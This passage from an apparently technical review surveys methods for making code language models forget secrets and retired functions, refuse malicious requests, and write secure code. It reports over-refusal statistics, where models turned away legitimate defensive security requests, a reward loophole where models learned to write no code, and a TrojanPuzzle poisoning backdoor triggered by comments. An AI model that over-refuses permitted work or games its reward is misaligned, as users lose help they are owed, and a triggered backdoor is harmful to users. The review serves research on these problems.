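With β set to 1, the strength of the push against the text is p/(p + p_base). If the base model gives the text a probability of 60%, the push starts at 0.50, then falls to 0.09 when the probability reaches 6% and to 0.01 at 0.6%. Under gradient ascent, it stays at 1. NPO is therefore less likely to ruin the model, but it may also stop before the model has forgotten enough.

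**PROD** gives the model a new set of probabilities to imitate. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, build the target for each token of the forgotten text in three steps:

1. Record the base model's probabilities for the next token.
2. Set the probability of the forgotten token to zero and scale up the others so that they sum to one.
3. Keep the most likely tokens that together reach 80%, drop the rest, and scale up again.

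The model then trains to match the target p_T:

L_PROD = −Σₜ Σᵥ p_T(v) · log p(v)

where the sums run over positions t in the text and tokens v in the vocabulary.

In an invented example based on the earlier insecure database query, the base model gives the quotation mark a 60% probability after `email =`, the percent sign 30%, a question mark (the placeholder in some other database libraries) 6%, and everything else 4%. Removing the quotation mark and rescaling leaves 75% for the percent sign, 15% for the question mark and 10% for the rest. The first two together pass the 80% threshold, so only they are kept, and the target becomes 83% for the percent sign and 17% for the question mark. The loss at this position starts at about 1.47 and reaches its minimum of 0.45 when the model matches the target, which is a natural point to stop training.

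In this example both surviving tokens happen to be safe, but PROD has no mechanism for checking this. If the second most likely token had begun another insecure query, PROD would have made that query more likely.

Jiang and colleagues compute the target once, from the base model, because recomputing it during training tended to make the model repeat the most frequent token. When they gave the token to be forgotten a negative target, to suppress it more strongly, the model collapsed.

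### How PROD compared with older methods

Jiang and colleagues first tested whether older methods could make CodeLlama-7B forget copyrighted code. They tried gradient ascent, NPO, direct preference optimisation with a stock reply such as "I don't know" as the preferred answer, and FLAT, which also trains the model towards a stock reply. These methods achieved about 90% forgetting, but the models lost more than 60% of their ability to solve HumanEval problems. Some models refused to write code, while others repeated line breaks or special markers from training, or wrote code with broken syntax.

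Part of that loss may come from how Jiang and colleagues tuned the methods. They chose each method's learning rate to maximise forgetting, which favours aggressive settings.

They then compared PROD with the same four methods on three tasks:

- **Copyrighted code.** The model had to forget 100 whole files from The Stack, a public collection of source code. The researchers first trained it on those files so that it had certainly memorised them. In the test they gave it the first half of a file and measured how little its continuation resembled the second half.
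- **Insecure code.** The model had to forget 1,916 insecure examples covering eight languages and 50 CWEs, again after extra training on them. Half the score measured difference from the original insecure code, and the other half was the share of outputs that passed a static analyser.
- **Outdated functions.** The data covered 252 software packages. For each one, Jiang and colleagues picked a middle version number and treated functions from earlier versions as outdated. The score was the share of prompts on which the model wrote the expected function from a later version.

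They measured the balance between forgetting and HumanEval performance with a Pareto dominance ratio, the share of competing results that a method dominates. One result dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

| Task | PROD | Best older method |
|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted code | 0.418 | 0.153 (gradient ascent) |
| Insecure code | 0.704 | 0.245 (NPO) |
| Outdated functions | 0.580 | 0.516 (NPO) |

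The paper reports an average relative improvement of 124%. Nearly all of that improvement comes from the first two tasks, since on outdated functions PROD's ratio was only 12% higher than NPO's. The ratio measures how often a method wins, not by how much.

PROD also made Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and StarCoder-7B forget copyrighted code almost completely, while preserving more of their programming ability than the older methods did. CodeLlama and StarCoder kept more of that ability than Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder.

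Useless output, such as an empty continuation, does well on the first two scores. The HumanEval score can detect a model that has collapsed entirely, but not one that fails only near the forgotten material. However, three developers who compared samples without knowing which method produced them preferred PROD's output in 76% to 92% of comparisons, often because the alternatives were empty or messy.

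Jiang and colleagues also tried to recover the copyrighted code by prompting the models with opening passages of various lengths. They compared the continuations with the original using BLEU, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1. PROD's continuations scored about 0.05, while every older method's scored above 0.3.

The comparison probably favours PROD unfairly. Jiang and colleagues tested only versions that kept at least 60% of their programming ability, to exclude models that resisted the attack only because they were broken. But models trained with the older methods fell below that level by the time they had forgotten 90% of the target, so the versions that qualified had probably forgotten much less. The attack also closely resembles the ordinary test, in which the model receives the first half of the file. It does not cover later training or compression, either of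 which might restore unlearned material.

### CodeEraser: forgetting only the secret

A file that contains a password is usually ordinary code apart from the password, so unlearning the whole file would needlessly remove useful knowledge from the model. *Scrub It Out!* (Chu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeEraser, which targets only the secret.

They used an automatic detector to search about 5.3 million Python files for e-mail addresses, IP addresses, keys and similar data, and found some in 18% of the files. To measure how well a model had memorised a secret, they gave the model the text before each token of the secret and counted how often its top prediction was correct. They called a secret memorised if this accuracy was higher than the model's average on code it had never seen. By that standard, CodeParrot-small (110 million parameters) had memorised secrets in 376,740 files,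 about 7% of the total.

For each of five models, Chu and colleagues then collected 10,000 files whose secrets the model had memorised with an accuracy of around 90% or more, giving a dataset of 50,000 samples. The main experiments erased secrets from 32 of these files at a time.

Suppose one of the files contains this line:

```python
config = {"user": "admin", "password": "k7Qz91"}
```

CodeEraser splits it into the secret s, which is `k7Qz91`, and the context c, which is everything else. The loss is

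L = log p(s) − γ · log p(c) + λ · ( α · KL_r − KL_s )

The first term is gradient ascent on the secret, and the second is ordinary training on the code around it. Together they amount to gradient difference, with the retained text taken from the same file. KL_r and KL_s measure how far the model has moved from the base model on unrelated code and on the secret, respectively. The last term keeps the model close to the base model on unrelated code and pushes it away on the secret. Chu and colleagues set γ to 0.5, λ to 0.1 and α to 1.

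| Model | Accuracy on secrets, before | After CodeEraser | HumanEval pass@1, before | After gradient ascent | After CodeEraser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeParrot-small (110M) | 99.7% | 18.7% | 3.5% | 2.1% | 3.7% |
| CodeParrot (1.5B) | 99.7% | 15.2% | 4.3% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| CodeGen-350M | 99.3% | 45.1% | 13.4% | 11.7% | 13.4% |
| CodeGen-2B | 99.9% | 31.7% | 24.7% | 21.2% | 23.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 96.3% | 8.5% | 61.1% | 40.7% | 61.7% |

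Gradient ascent on whole files reduced the Qwen model's programming score by a third, while CodeEraser caused no measurable drop. Erasing 32 samples from the model took about 25 minutes.

This is a better test of leakage than Yang and Lo's experiment on e-mail addresses, which sampled outputs with no prompt, because Chu and colleagues gave each model the text that comes before the secret. But their criterion for success is lenient. They count a secret as forgotten once accuracy falls below the model's average on unseen code, which is between 41% and 54%. Unseen code is much easier to predict than a random key, because so much of it is brackets and common names. If CodeGen-350M still predicts 45% of the tokens in a set of secrets, it probably retains a good deal of information about them.

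The criterion also applies to the average over all 32 samples, so the group could pass while one password remains fully extractable, and for secrets that one failure matters more than the average.

The other problem is that CodeEraser can damage a model when it erases many samples at once. CodeParrot's programming ability held up when Chu and colleagues erased up to 128 samples but declined noticeably at 256 and 512. A developer could use CodeEraser to handle individual deletion requests, but these results give no reason to think it could clear hundreds of thousands of memorised secrets from a model. It also can't erase a secret that the detector misses.

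### Outdated functions and MUDAPIBench

When a model unlearns a retired function rather than a secret, it should still be able to do the function's job, with the replacement function or in some other way. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this, MUDAPIBench, which starts from the 145 function replacements in eight Python libraries that Wang and colleagues had collected.

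Liu and colleagues took 65,596 real functions that call one of the new versions and cut each off just before the call. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, StarCoder2-3B and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B each completed every function five times. A case went into a model's benchmark only if at least one of that model's five completions used the retired function, so the training always targets something the model does. They ended up with more than 7,000 training cases across the three models and held back about as many prompts for testing.

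They trained each model with eight unlearning methods, using LoRA at rank 16. For methods that need text to retain, they used the model's own completions, picking for each prompt the one containing the non-retired function that the model had chosen most often.

The tests covered new prompts for the same retired functions, similar code that involved neither the old function nor its replacement, and HumanEval. These are averages over the three models, calculated from the published results. The first two columns come from the unseen prompts:

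| Method | Uses retired function | Uses its replacement | Unrelated function calls unchanged | HumanEval pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 30.8% | 17.1% | – | 47.0% |
| Gradient difference | 3.7% | 23.5% | 85.6% | 46.8% |
| NPO | 13.7% | 23.8% | 93.1% | 48.2% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 11.0% | 23.2% | 91.1% | 43.5% |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 8.5% | 17.9% | 75.8% | 45.9% |
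| PROD | 8.6% | 11.4% | 71.3% | 41.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 5.8% | 12.3% | 65.1% | 42.9% |
| SimNPO (NPO without the base model) | 3.7% | 7.8% | 61.3% | 38.8% |
| Training on random labels | 0.3% | 0.3% | 48.5% | 6.3% |
| AdaLoRA-L (model editing) | 0.5% | 66.4% | 47.6% | 3.9% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that gradient difference offers the best balance, and the averages support this. Gradient difference nearly eliminated calls to the retired functions, worked as well on unseen prompts as on the training prompts, and left HumanEval scores almost unchanged. NPO is a reasonable choice when preserving other code matters more, but it left nearly four times as many retired calls.

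Models trained on random labels could barely program but still scored 48.5% on unrelated functions, perhaps because many of the original completions contained no function call to lose. A score of 50% is therefore close to the worst possible, and the gap between gradient difference and PROD is larger than the scores suggest. Gradient difference was also less precise on DeepSeek-Coder (76.5%) than on Qwen2.5-Coder (95.2%).

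The results also vary by library. After unlearning with gradient difference, the models still used retired SciPy functions in 14% to 21% of completions on unseen prompts, but used retired TensorFlow functions in at most 2.4%.

Functions that a library retired after the model's training cutoff were harder to suppress. With gradient difference, StarCoder2 used them in 16.0% of completions, compared with 3.5% for functions retired earlier, and DeepSeek-Coder used them in 12.2%, compared with 1.7%. The later group contains only three functions for StarCoder2 and seven for DeepSeek-Coder, so the exact figures may be unreliable. But developers most need to update a model for these functions, because its training data contains no sign that they are out of date.

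MUDAPIBench checks which function a completion calls and does not run the code. A completion that avoids the retired function may still be wrong.

### Why the two studies favour different methods

Jiang and colleagues did not test gradient difference, so their results do not contradict the finding that it works better than PROD. None of the methods they compared with PROD trained on code the model should keep. Gradient difference does, and this gives it an advantage over PROD, which trains only on the text to be forgotten. The retained examples in MUDAPIBench are especially helpful because each one is a good answer to the same prompt that produced the retired function.

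The targets also differ in length. PROD's lead over competing methods was largest on whole files and insecure code and small on single functions, which are all that MUDAPIBench contains. Gradient difference might do much worse on whole files, where it would have to lower the probability of hundreds of tokens that are mostly ordinary code, but neither study tested this.

The two studies define an outdated function differently. Jiang and colleagues count any function from the earlier half of a package's versions, whether or not the developers ever retired it. They did not check that the model used the function before they trained it to stop. They also measured side effects only with HumanEval, which would not have revealed PROD's effect on calls to unrelated functions.

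Different settings may explain some of the rest. Jiang and colleagues used models with about 7 billion parameters and set NPO's β to 0.1, while Liu and colleagues used models with 1.3 to 3 billion and set it to 1. The higher β makes NPO's updates shrink sooner, which may be why Liu and colleagues' models forgot less with NPO than with the other methods tested.

For outdated functions, MUDAPIBench is the more convincing of the two because it tests functions that were actually retired and confirms that each model used them before unlearning. For copyrighted files, PROD has the better evidence, although nobody has yet compared it on these files with a method that uses retained examples.

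### Editing in the replacement

AdaLoRA-L uses model editing to deal with outdated functions. It uses gradients to find the layers that matter most for a particular function, then changes only those layers so that the model writes the replacement.

After editing, the models in MUDAPIBench used the replacement function in 66.4% of completions on unseen prompts, up from 17.1%. But their average HumanEval score fell from 47.0% to 3.9%, and DeepSeek-Coder's fell to zero. Restricting the edits to certain layers did not contain the damage. Chhetri and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they made many edits to one model, and MUDAPIBench requires thousands.

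The edited models also lost other ways of doing the same task. One prompt breaks off where the program should check whether an object has reached its goal. Of the base model's five completions, one used the retired `torch.norm`, one used its replacement `torch.linalg.norm`, and three used other functions, such as `torch.abs`. After editing with AdaLoRA-L, all five used the replacement. After unlearning with gradient difference, two used the replacement and three took other approaches.

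Across all the unseen prompts, models reused after AdaLoRA-L only about 5% of the other functions they had originally used, compared with 34% after gradient difference. Even an unchanged model would score below 100%, because a second set of random completions would differ from the first.

If a developer only wants the new function in place of the old one, software outside the model can make the swap. Wang and colleagues proposed a tool that detects retired functions in the model's output, inserts the replacement and has the model continue from there. This slows completion but leaves the model's other abilities intact, and a developer can add a newly retired function to the list without any training.

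## Experiments on refusing malicious requests

In the experiments so far, the requests were ordinary but the model's answers contained something unwanted, such as an insecure query or a leaked key. A request for malware is itself the problem, and a static analyser may find nothing wrong with the code. The developer wants the model to refuse such requests, so it has to infer what the code is for.

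### One program, two uses

A computer on a network offers its services through numbered ports, such as port 443 for secure web pages. A port scanner tries to connect to each port and lists the ones that accept:

```python
def open_ports(host, ports):
    found = []
    for port in ports:
        with socket.socket() as s:
            s.settimeout(1)
            if s.connect_ex((host, port)) == 0:
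                found.append(port)
    return found
```

Administrators run programs like this on their own machines to find services that someone forgot to switch off. An intruder can run the same program on someone else's machine to look for a way in. The two uses differ in who owns `host` and whether the owner agreed to the scan. The code shows neither, so the model has to rely on what the user says, which may be a lie.

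*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a model refused one request but answered another for identical actions. The paper proposes judging requests by their content. It weighs how much the answer would contribute to an attack, and the risk involved, against how much it would help defenders and how often legitimate users need it. Technical difficulty affects both sides of this comparison. A request for a port scanner would probably be allowed, since administrators often need one and attackers can easily find one elsewhere.

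### Over-refusal in security work

Over-refusal means refusing a legitimate request. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured it on 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3 70B. These figures count vague answers that avoided practical detail as refusals. The models date from 2024, so current ones may behave differently.

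The models refused 43.8% of requests for help making a system harder to attack and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware, but no requests to analyse logs. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests.

Models refused 21.8% of requests from students who said they had permission and 11.6% of requests from those who did not. When Campbell and colleagues removed the statements of permission from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7%, which suggests that most of the difference did not come from these students asking for more sensitive things. One possible explanation is that people who try to trick models often claim to have permission, so models have learned to refuse requests that include the claim more often.

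Ordinary programming tasks would not have revealed this over-refusal, so a useful test needs legitimate requests that resemble attacks. *SkillShield* (2026) tested six models on 731 ordinary tasks, with security instructions in the prompt. In 32 of 36 configurations, the models refused at most 0.68% of the tasks. The rate reached 16.3% in one configuration, whose instructions relied on broad warning signs that can also appear in harmless tasks.

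### PurpCode: learning the rules

Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025), in *PurpCode*, trained models to refuse malicious requests and to write secure code for everyone else. They started from two open models, Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion parameters, which are larger than most models in this field. Training has two stages, beginning with rule learning:

1. The model receives a request together with written rules. The rules forbid vulnerable code and practical help with attacks, but allow general explanations of security. For coding tasks, they also describe the weakness that the task tends to cause.
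2. The model writes eight responses, each of which analyses the user's intent and the safety of the request before answering.
3. Automatic checks reject the bad responses, and the researchers keep one of those that pass.
4. Fine-tuning trains the model to produce that response when the prompt contains only a short reminder of the rules, so it has to recall the details itself.

This stage used about 32,000 examples, of which about 12,000 concerned secure code, 8,000 malicious requests, 8,000 ordinary programming and 4,000 basic questions about security. The security questions teach the model to answer some questions that mention attacks.

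The malicious requests came from real conversations with chatbots and from collections produced by experts and language models. For the secure-coding tasks, Liu and colleagues gathered 7,288 programs in which a static analyser had confirmed a vulnerability, covering 90 CWEs. They then had DeepSeek-R1 write requests likely to lead to similar code. They also added disguised versions of both kinds of request.

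### Rewarding useful answers as well as safe ones

The second stage is reinforcement learning on about 143,000 examples, only 8,000 of them malicious requests. Different checks score the model's responses:

- **Secure coding:** CodeGuru, a static analyser from Amazon, looks for vulnerabilities.
- **Malicious requests:** another language model judges whether the response helps with an attack.
- **Ordinary programming:** the code has to pass tests.
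- **Security questions:** a language model judges whether the response answers the question appropriately.

A response receives a reward of 1 if it passes its checks and 0 if it fails. With only these two rewards, models learned to write no code, because that always counted as secure. Liu and colleagues therefore gave refusals without code a reward of 0.8 on secure-coding tasks and reserved the full reward for secure code.

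The effect of the 0.8 depends on the model's other responses to the same request, because training uses each response's advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is the reward for response i, and the mean and standard deviation are over all the responses to that request. Suppose the model writes four responses: one secure program, one refusal and two vulnerable programs. The rewards are 1, 0.8, 0 and 0, and the refusal has an advantage of about 0.77, so training makes refusing more likely. If the other three responses are all secure, the refusal's advantage is about −1.73 and training makes refusing less likely.

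The model therefore learns to refuse tasks it cannot do securely, and to stop refusing as it gets better at them. But if it never finds a secure solution to an innocent task, refusing always earns the highest reward.

### PurpCode's results

These are the results for the 32-billion-parameter model:

| Test | Base model | After rule learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to requests for help with attacks (CyberSecEval) | 98.0% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
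| Safe responses to human testers seeking such help | 94.7% | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| Legitimate security requests answered (CyberSecEval) | 84.4% | 62.5% | 92.7% |
| Secure code (CyberSecEval) | 64.8% | 68.5% | 80.8% |
| Secure code (CodeLMSec) | 29.2% | 71.4% | 94.8% |
| Secure and working code (CWEval, Python) | 40.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% |
| HumanEval+ pass@1 | 83.5% | 81.1% | 83.5% |

The training made little difference to how safely the model responded to malicious requests, because the base model already responded safely 98% of the time with safety rules in its prompt. Every model in the comparison had these rules.

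Over-refusal changed much more. Of 750 legitimate requests that sound suspicious, the base model failed to answer about 117 appropriately. Rule learning raised that to about 281, and reinforcement learning reduced it to about 55. The smaller model improved at both stages, appropriately answering 90.1% of the requests before training, 93.9% after rule learning and 97.9% after reinforcement learning. Two commercial models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, answered 96.1% and 92.5%.

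Liu and colleagues also built a test of over-refusal, XSCode, with 589 harmless coding requests. The final 32-billion-parameter model gave a secure answer to 93.5% of them, up from 86.6%. However, the instructions for generating the requests excluded tools with both good and bad uses, such as scanners, so the test doesn't cover requests like the one for a port scanner.

The smaller model became slightly less safe after fine-tuning. Its rate of safe responses to CyberSecEval's attack requests fell from 99.1% to 96.2% (from about 9 unsafe responses per 1,000 to 38). Liu and colleagues suggest that this drop was random. It is too large to come from the choice of test requests, but it may vary between training runs, since a version whose training examples were selected differently scored 99.2%.

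The larger model also resisted most disguised requests. It responded safely 95.7% of the time against an automated attack that searches for wording that gets a model to comply, compared with 14.1% for Qwen3-32B. When the attack was spread over several turns, it responded safely 87.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. The reinforcement learning had used only single-turn requests.

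CodeGuru both supplied the training reward and graded the CyberSecEval programs, which weakens those results for secure code. CodeLMSec uses CodeQL instead, so the large gain there is better evidence. The published CWEval scores are all multiples of 4%, which suggests a test of 25 tasks. If so, the model went from solving 10 to solving 12.

Liu and colleagues also trained the smaller model with two earlier methods for secure code, ProSec and SafeCoder. ProSec, which uses preference pairs, reduced the rate of safe responses to CyberSecEval's attack requests from 99.1% to 82.5%. SafeCoder reduced the share of legitimate security requests answered from 90.1% to 26.3%, and Liu and colleagues conclude that its apparent security depends largely on over-refusal. But their judge also counted irrelevant and unsafe answers as over-refusals. Because SafeCoder also lowered the model's HumanEval+ score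 from 79.9% to 48.8%, some of the counted refusals may have been bad answers from a less capable model.

### MOCHA: malicious tasks over several turns

A user can hide a malicious task by splitting it into smaller requests that each look harmless. To refuse, the model has to recognise the overall task. *MOCHA* (Wahed, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset for testing and training this ability. The dataset covers 13 types of malware and has 1,821 direct requests, 5,430 disguised ones and 3,601 conversations that split a task over up to five turns.

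Most models from 2024 refused the conversations far less often than the disguised single requests. GPT-4o's refusal rate was 45 percentage points lower for the conversations, and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's was 54 points lower.

Wahed and colleagues then used LoRA to fine-tune nine open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained on 10,084 malicious examples mixed with 10,000 ordinary coding tasks, which were there to protect the models' programming ability. (The malicious training examples are available only on request, according to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review.) These are the results for five of the models:

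| Model | MOCHA refusals, before | After | RMCBench refusals, before | After | Coding score, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 8.3% | 30.0% | 16.0% | 20.3% | 50.0% | 46.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 34.5% | 53.5% | 51.2% | 61.7% | 76.0% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 49.0% | 79.8% | 66.4% | 90.2% | 80.1% | 79.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 15.8% | 41.3% | 27.0% | 44.9% | 69.3% | 68.8% |
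| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 51.0% | 12.9% | 39.5% | 55.6% | 58.9% |

(The coding score is the average pass@1 on HumanEval+ and an extended version of MBPP.)

Fine-tuning raised the average refusal rate on MOCHA across all nine models from about 22% to 48%. Telling the models in the prompt to reject malicious requests raised it only to about 26%. The effect of fine-tuning also generalised beyond the types of malware in the training data. Wahed and colleagues left logic bombs out of training, and refusals of requests for them still rose by about 23 points, compared with 28 points on the test of the other types.

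Fine-tuning also raised refusal rates on four tests from other researchers, by an average of 19.7 points. The abstract's figure of "up to 32.4%" is the average gain on MaliciousGPT, a small test that showed the largest gain of the four. The gain on RMCBench, a larger test, was 28.1 points. On AdvBench, every model already refused at least 94% of the requests before fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning lowered coding scores by only about one point on average, with the largest loss in the smallest model. But Wahed and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, and standard programming problems rarely resemble attacks. A model that refused anything involving passwords or network connections could therefore do well on both MOCHA and the coding tests. The paper gives examples in which the fine-tuned model helps until a conversation becomes openly malicious, but a few examples are not enough to estimate how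 often it refuses legitimate users.

The conversations are also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker could adapt to the model's answers. The model may therefore refuse less often in real attacks than in these tests.

### Refusal rates and harm

A refusal rate depends on which requests are in the test. Young and Moody point out in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) that most tests mix requests for working malware with requests for knowledge about attacks. On a test with equal numbers of each, a model that refuses every request for malware but answers every request for knowledge would have a refusal rate of 50%, and so would a model that does the opposite.

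To separate requests for code from requests for knowledge, Young and Moody had five language models classify 3,133 requests from four existing tests. All five agreed on 69.3% of them. The resulting collection has 1,554 requests for code and 388 for knowledge. The paper does not test whether models treat the two groups differently.

Results also depend on how researchers phrase the requests and which judge scores the responses. Young and Moody cite a test in which refusals fell from roughly 61% to 40% when the researchers disguised the requests. Liu and colleagues replaced CyberSecEval's original judge because it often counted general explanations as help with an attack.

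Even a precise refusal rate would not measure how much harm the refusals prevent. An attacker can try again, and one success may be enough. If a model refuses 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. An answer may also be harmless, because the code may not work. Wahed and colleagues did not run the programs the models wrote.

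The harm prevented also depends on what the attacker does after a refusal. Many could find similar code online or switch to a model that does not refuse. Further training can also weaken a model's refusals. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* with a defence for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. Campbell and colleagues argue that defenders often have less choice of model, because their employers may require them to use one with safety training. Measuring the harm prevented would require comparing what attackers achieve with and without a model that complies, which neither PurpCode nor MOCHA did.

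## Side-by-side comparisons of fine-tuning methods

Most of the experiments so far test one new method, with its own data and loss. A developer also has to decide which parameters to train: a LoRA update, a prefix, or a few vectors at the front of the prompt (prompt tuning). Several studies have compared these options on the same models. In the largest, prompt tuning improved code security the most, although it usually trains the fewest parameters. Other studies rank the methods differently, and two from 2026 compare fine-tuning with writing a better prompt.

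### Seven methods on eight models

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods*, trained eight open models with 1 to 16 billion parameters, including CodeLlama-7B and five CodeGen models. They compared LoRA, QLoRA, prefix tuning, prompt tuning, (IA)³, SVEN and P-tuning, a method related to prompt tuning in which a small network produces the trained vectors.

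The training data came from a public collection of about 150,000 Python files, which were scanned with three static analysers (Bandit, Semgrep and Snyk). Some of the flagged files were repaired automatically, and three security experts reviewed another 17,907 by hand in three weeks, about 400 per person per working day. This left 140,668 snippets that passed all three analysers.

Every method except SVEN used the ordinary loss on this secure code. The training data therefore included no insecure versions for contrast, and most of its tokens had nothing to do with security. SVEN's loss needs both secure and insecure examples, and the paper does not explain where the insecure ones came from.

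The test had 81 prompts covering 13 CWEs. Each model wrote one program per prompt at each of six sampling temperatures, 486 programs in all. A program counted as a success if it compiled and the analysers found no weakness in it. These are averages over the eight models, calculated from the published counts:

| Method | Programs that compiled | Compiled programs with no weakness found | Compiled and no weakness found |
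|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 69.8% | 73.3% | 51.2% |
| QLoRA | 64.0% | 77.7% | 49.7% |
| (IA)³ | 69.9% | 73.1% | 51.1% |
| LoRA | 71.5% | 78.7% | 56.3% |
| P-tuning | 72.4% | 79.3% | 57.4% |
| SVEN | 76.0% | 79.9% | 60.7% |
| Prefix tuning | 75.3% | 82.8% | 62.3% |
| Prompt tuning | 76.4% | 84.8% | 64.8% |

Prompt tuning performed best on seven of the eight models, and prefix tuning performed best on the other. The best result was with CodeGen2 16B, whose success rate rose from 67.28% to 80.86% with prompt tuning. About half of that gain came from the code compiling more often, since the share of compiled programs with no weakness rose only from 77.49% to 84.70%.

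In Lee and colleagues' tests on CodeGen2 16B, prompt tuning succeeded on 393 of 486 programs and prefix tuning on 385. That difference is well within chance, although they report that prompt tuning beat every other method by a statistically significant margin.

Five models did worse after QLoRA fine-tuning than without any fine-tuning. QLoRA's 4-bit rounding may be the cause, but the paper gives no score for a rounded model without fine-tuning, which would show whether it is.

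As with SafeCoder, the tools used to select training data overlapped with those used for grading. The paper lists Bandit and Snyk for both stages, and adds CodeQL at the grading stage to identify the types of weakness.

A smaller test in Java avoided the overlap between analysers by using SpotBugs and PMD to filter the training data and CodeQL to grade the results. Prompt tuning again performed best, but it raised CodeLlama's success rate only from 51.88% to 56.63%, compared with 55.14% to 71.81% in Python. The tasks also differed, so removing the overlap may not fully explain the smaller gain.

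Lee and colleagues checked that the programs from the security test compiled but did not run them. They measured working code separately with HumanEval, where prompt tuning raised pass@1 from 19.94% to 20.68% for CodeGen2 16B and from 35.09% to 37.89% for CodeLlama. They also reviewed 200 outputs of the security test by hand and judged that 94.5% did what the prompt asked, a surprisingly high share for models that solved at most 38% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt.

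### How much came from the sampling temperature

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure for CodeGen2 16B, 87.65%, which comes from choosing the best sampling temperature. The temperature T changes how strongly the software that picks each token favours the most probable one:

p_T(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / Σᵤ p(u)^(1/T)

At a temperature (T) of 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Suppose the model gives the quotation mark in the database function a probability of 60% and the percent sign 40%. At T = 0.5 these become 69% and 31%, and at T = 0 the software always picks the quotation mark.

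CodeGen2 16B's results at the two extremes show how much the temperature matters:

| Temperature | No training | Prompt tuning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.80% | 46.91% | 11.11 points |
| 1 | 80.17% | 87.65% | 7.48 points |

Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 added 44 points without any training, and prompt tuning at temperature 1 added about 7.5 more. The abstract's claim of about 203,700 fewer vulnerable snippets per million matches the gap between 87.65% and 67.28%, which compares the trained model at its best temperature with the untrained model averaged over all six temperatures. At temperature 1, the difference between the two models is only about 75,000 per million, and some of those are programs that failed to compile rather than vulnerable ones.

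The ranking of methods also depends on the sampling temperature. Averaged over the eight models, prompt tuning was the best at temperature 1, with 82.7% against 67.6% for no training. At temperature 0 it was the worst of the seven, with 29.9% against 33.3% for no training. Prompt tuning seems to have made secure code more common among the models' alternative outputs without making it the most likely output.

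(The results by temperature do not quite match the pooled ones. For CodeGen2 16B with prompt tuning, the six temperatures average 71.4%, although the pooled figure for what should be the same programs is 80.86%.)

Lee and colleagues think that higher temperatures help because they let the model produce secure patterns that are rare in its training data. In their samples, the share of code using such patterns rose from 12.4% at temperature 0 to 28.7% at temperature 1. But *DeepGuard* (2026) found the opposite effect with a stricter measure, which counted only programs that were both secure and working. Lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.1 raised their share by 11.77 points on a model with 8 billion parameters. Some programs that looked secure at high temperatures in the earlier study may not have worked.

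### Weaknesses that resisted training

Prompt and prefix tuning reduced SQL injection and command injection by about 92%, according to Lee and colleagues, but did little about path traversal (CWE-22) and hard-coded passwords (CWE-798). One of their examples has both:

```python
fpath = os.path.join('files', request.args.get('path', ''))
if authenticate_user(request, password="Aw3s0m3_P@55"):
```

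A visitor who asks for `../config.py` gets a file from outside the `files` folder, and anyone who reads the code learns the password. The suggested reason is that these weaknesses have no fixed form. The fix for SQL injection looks much the same everywhere, but a password can be any string, and a safe path depends on which folder the program is meant to serve.

This is plausible for passwords but less so for path traversal, which other experiments have reduced. *An Exploratory Study on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Secure Code Generation* (Li, Rabbi and colleagues, 2024) reports a large improvement on path traversal after training CodeGen2-7B on real repairs with LoRA. The training data may therefore matter more than the form of the weakness, because a file that passes an analyser may contain no safe path check.

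### A poisoned model

Lee and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning can undo sabotage. In an attack called TrojanPuzzle, someone plants files in a model's training data so that it learns to write insecure code whenever the comment describing a function contains a certain trigger. They poisoned CodeGen 6B in this way for four weaknesses, trained it with each method, and gave it nine trigger prompts per weakness:

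| Weakness | Poisoned model | LoRA | Prefix tuning | Prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 6 of 9 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Cross-site scripting | 5 of 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| SQL injection | 3 of 9 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Unsafe loading of data | 5 of 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 19 of 36 | 11 | 7 | 7 |

The drop from 19 to 7 is encouraging, but SQL injection, which training had nearly eliminated in the main test, got slightly worse. The paper also gives no results for an unpoisoned CodeGen on the same 36 prompts, so it is impossible to tell whether training weakened the trigger or just made the model's code safer in general. Either way, the sabotage is still in the model, because all seven methods leave the original weights fixed.

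### C and C++

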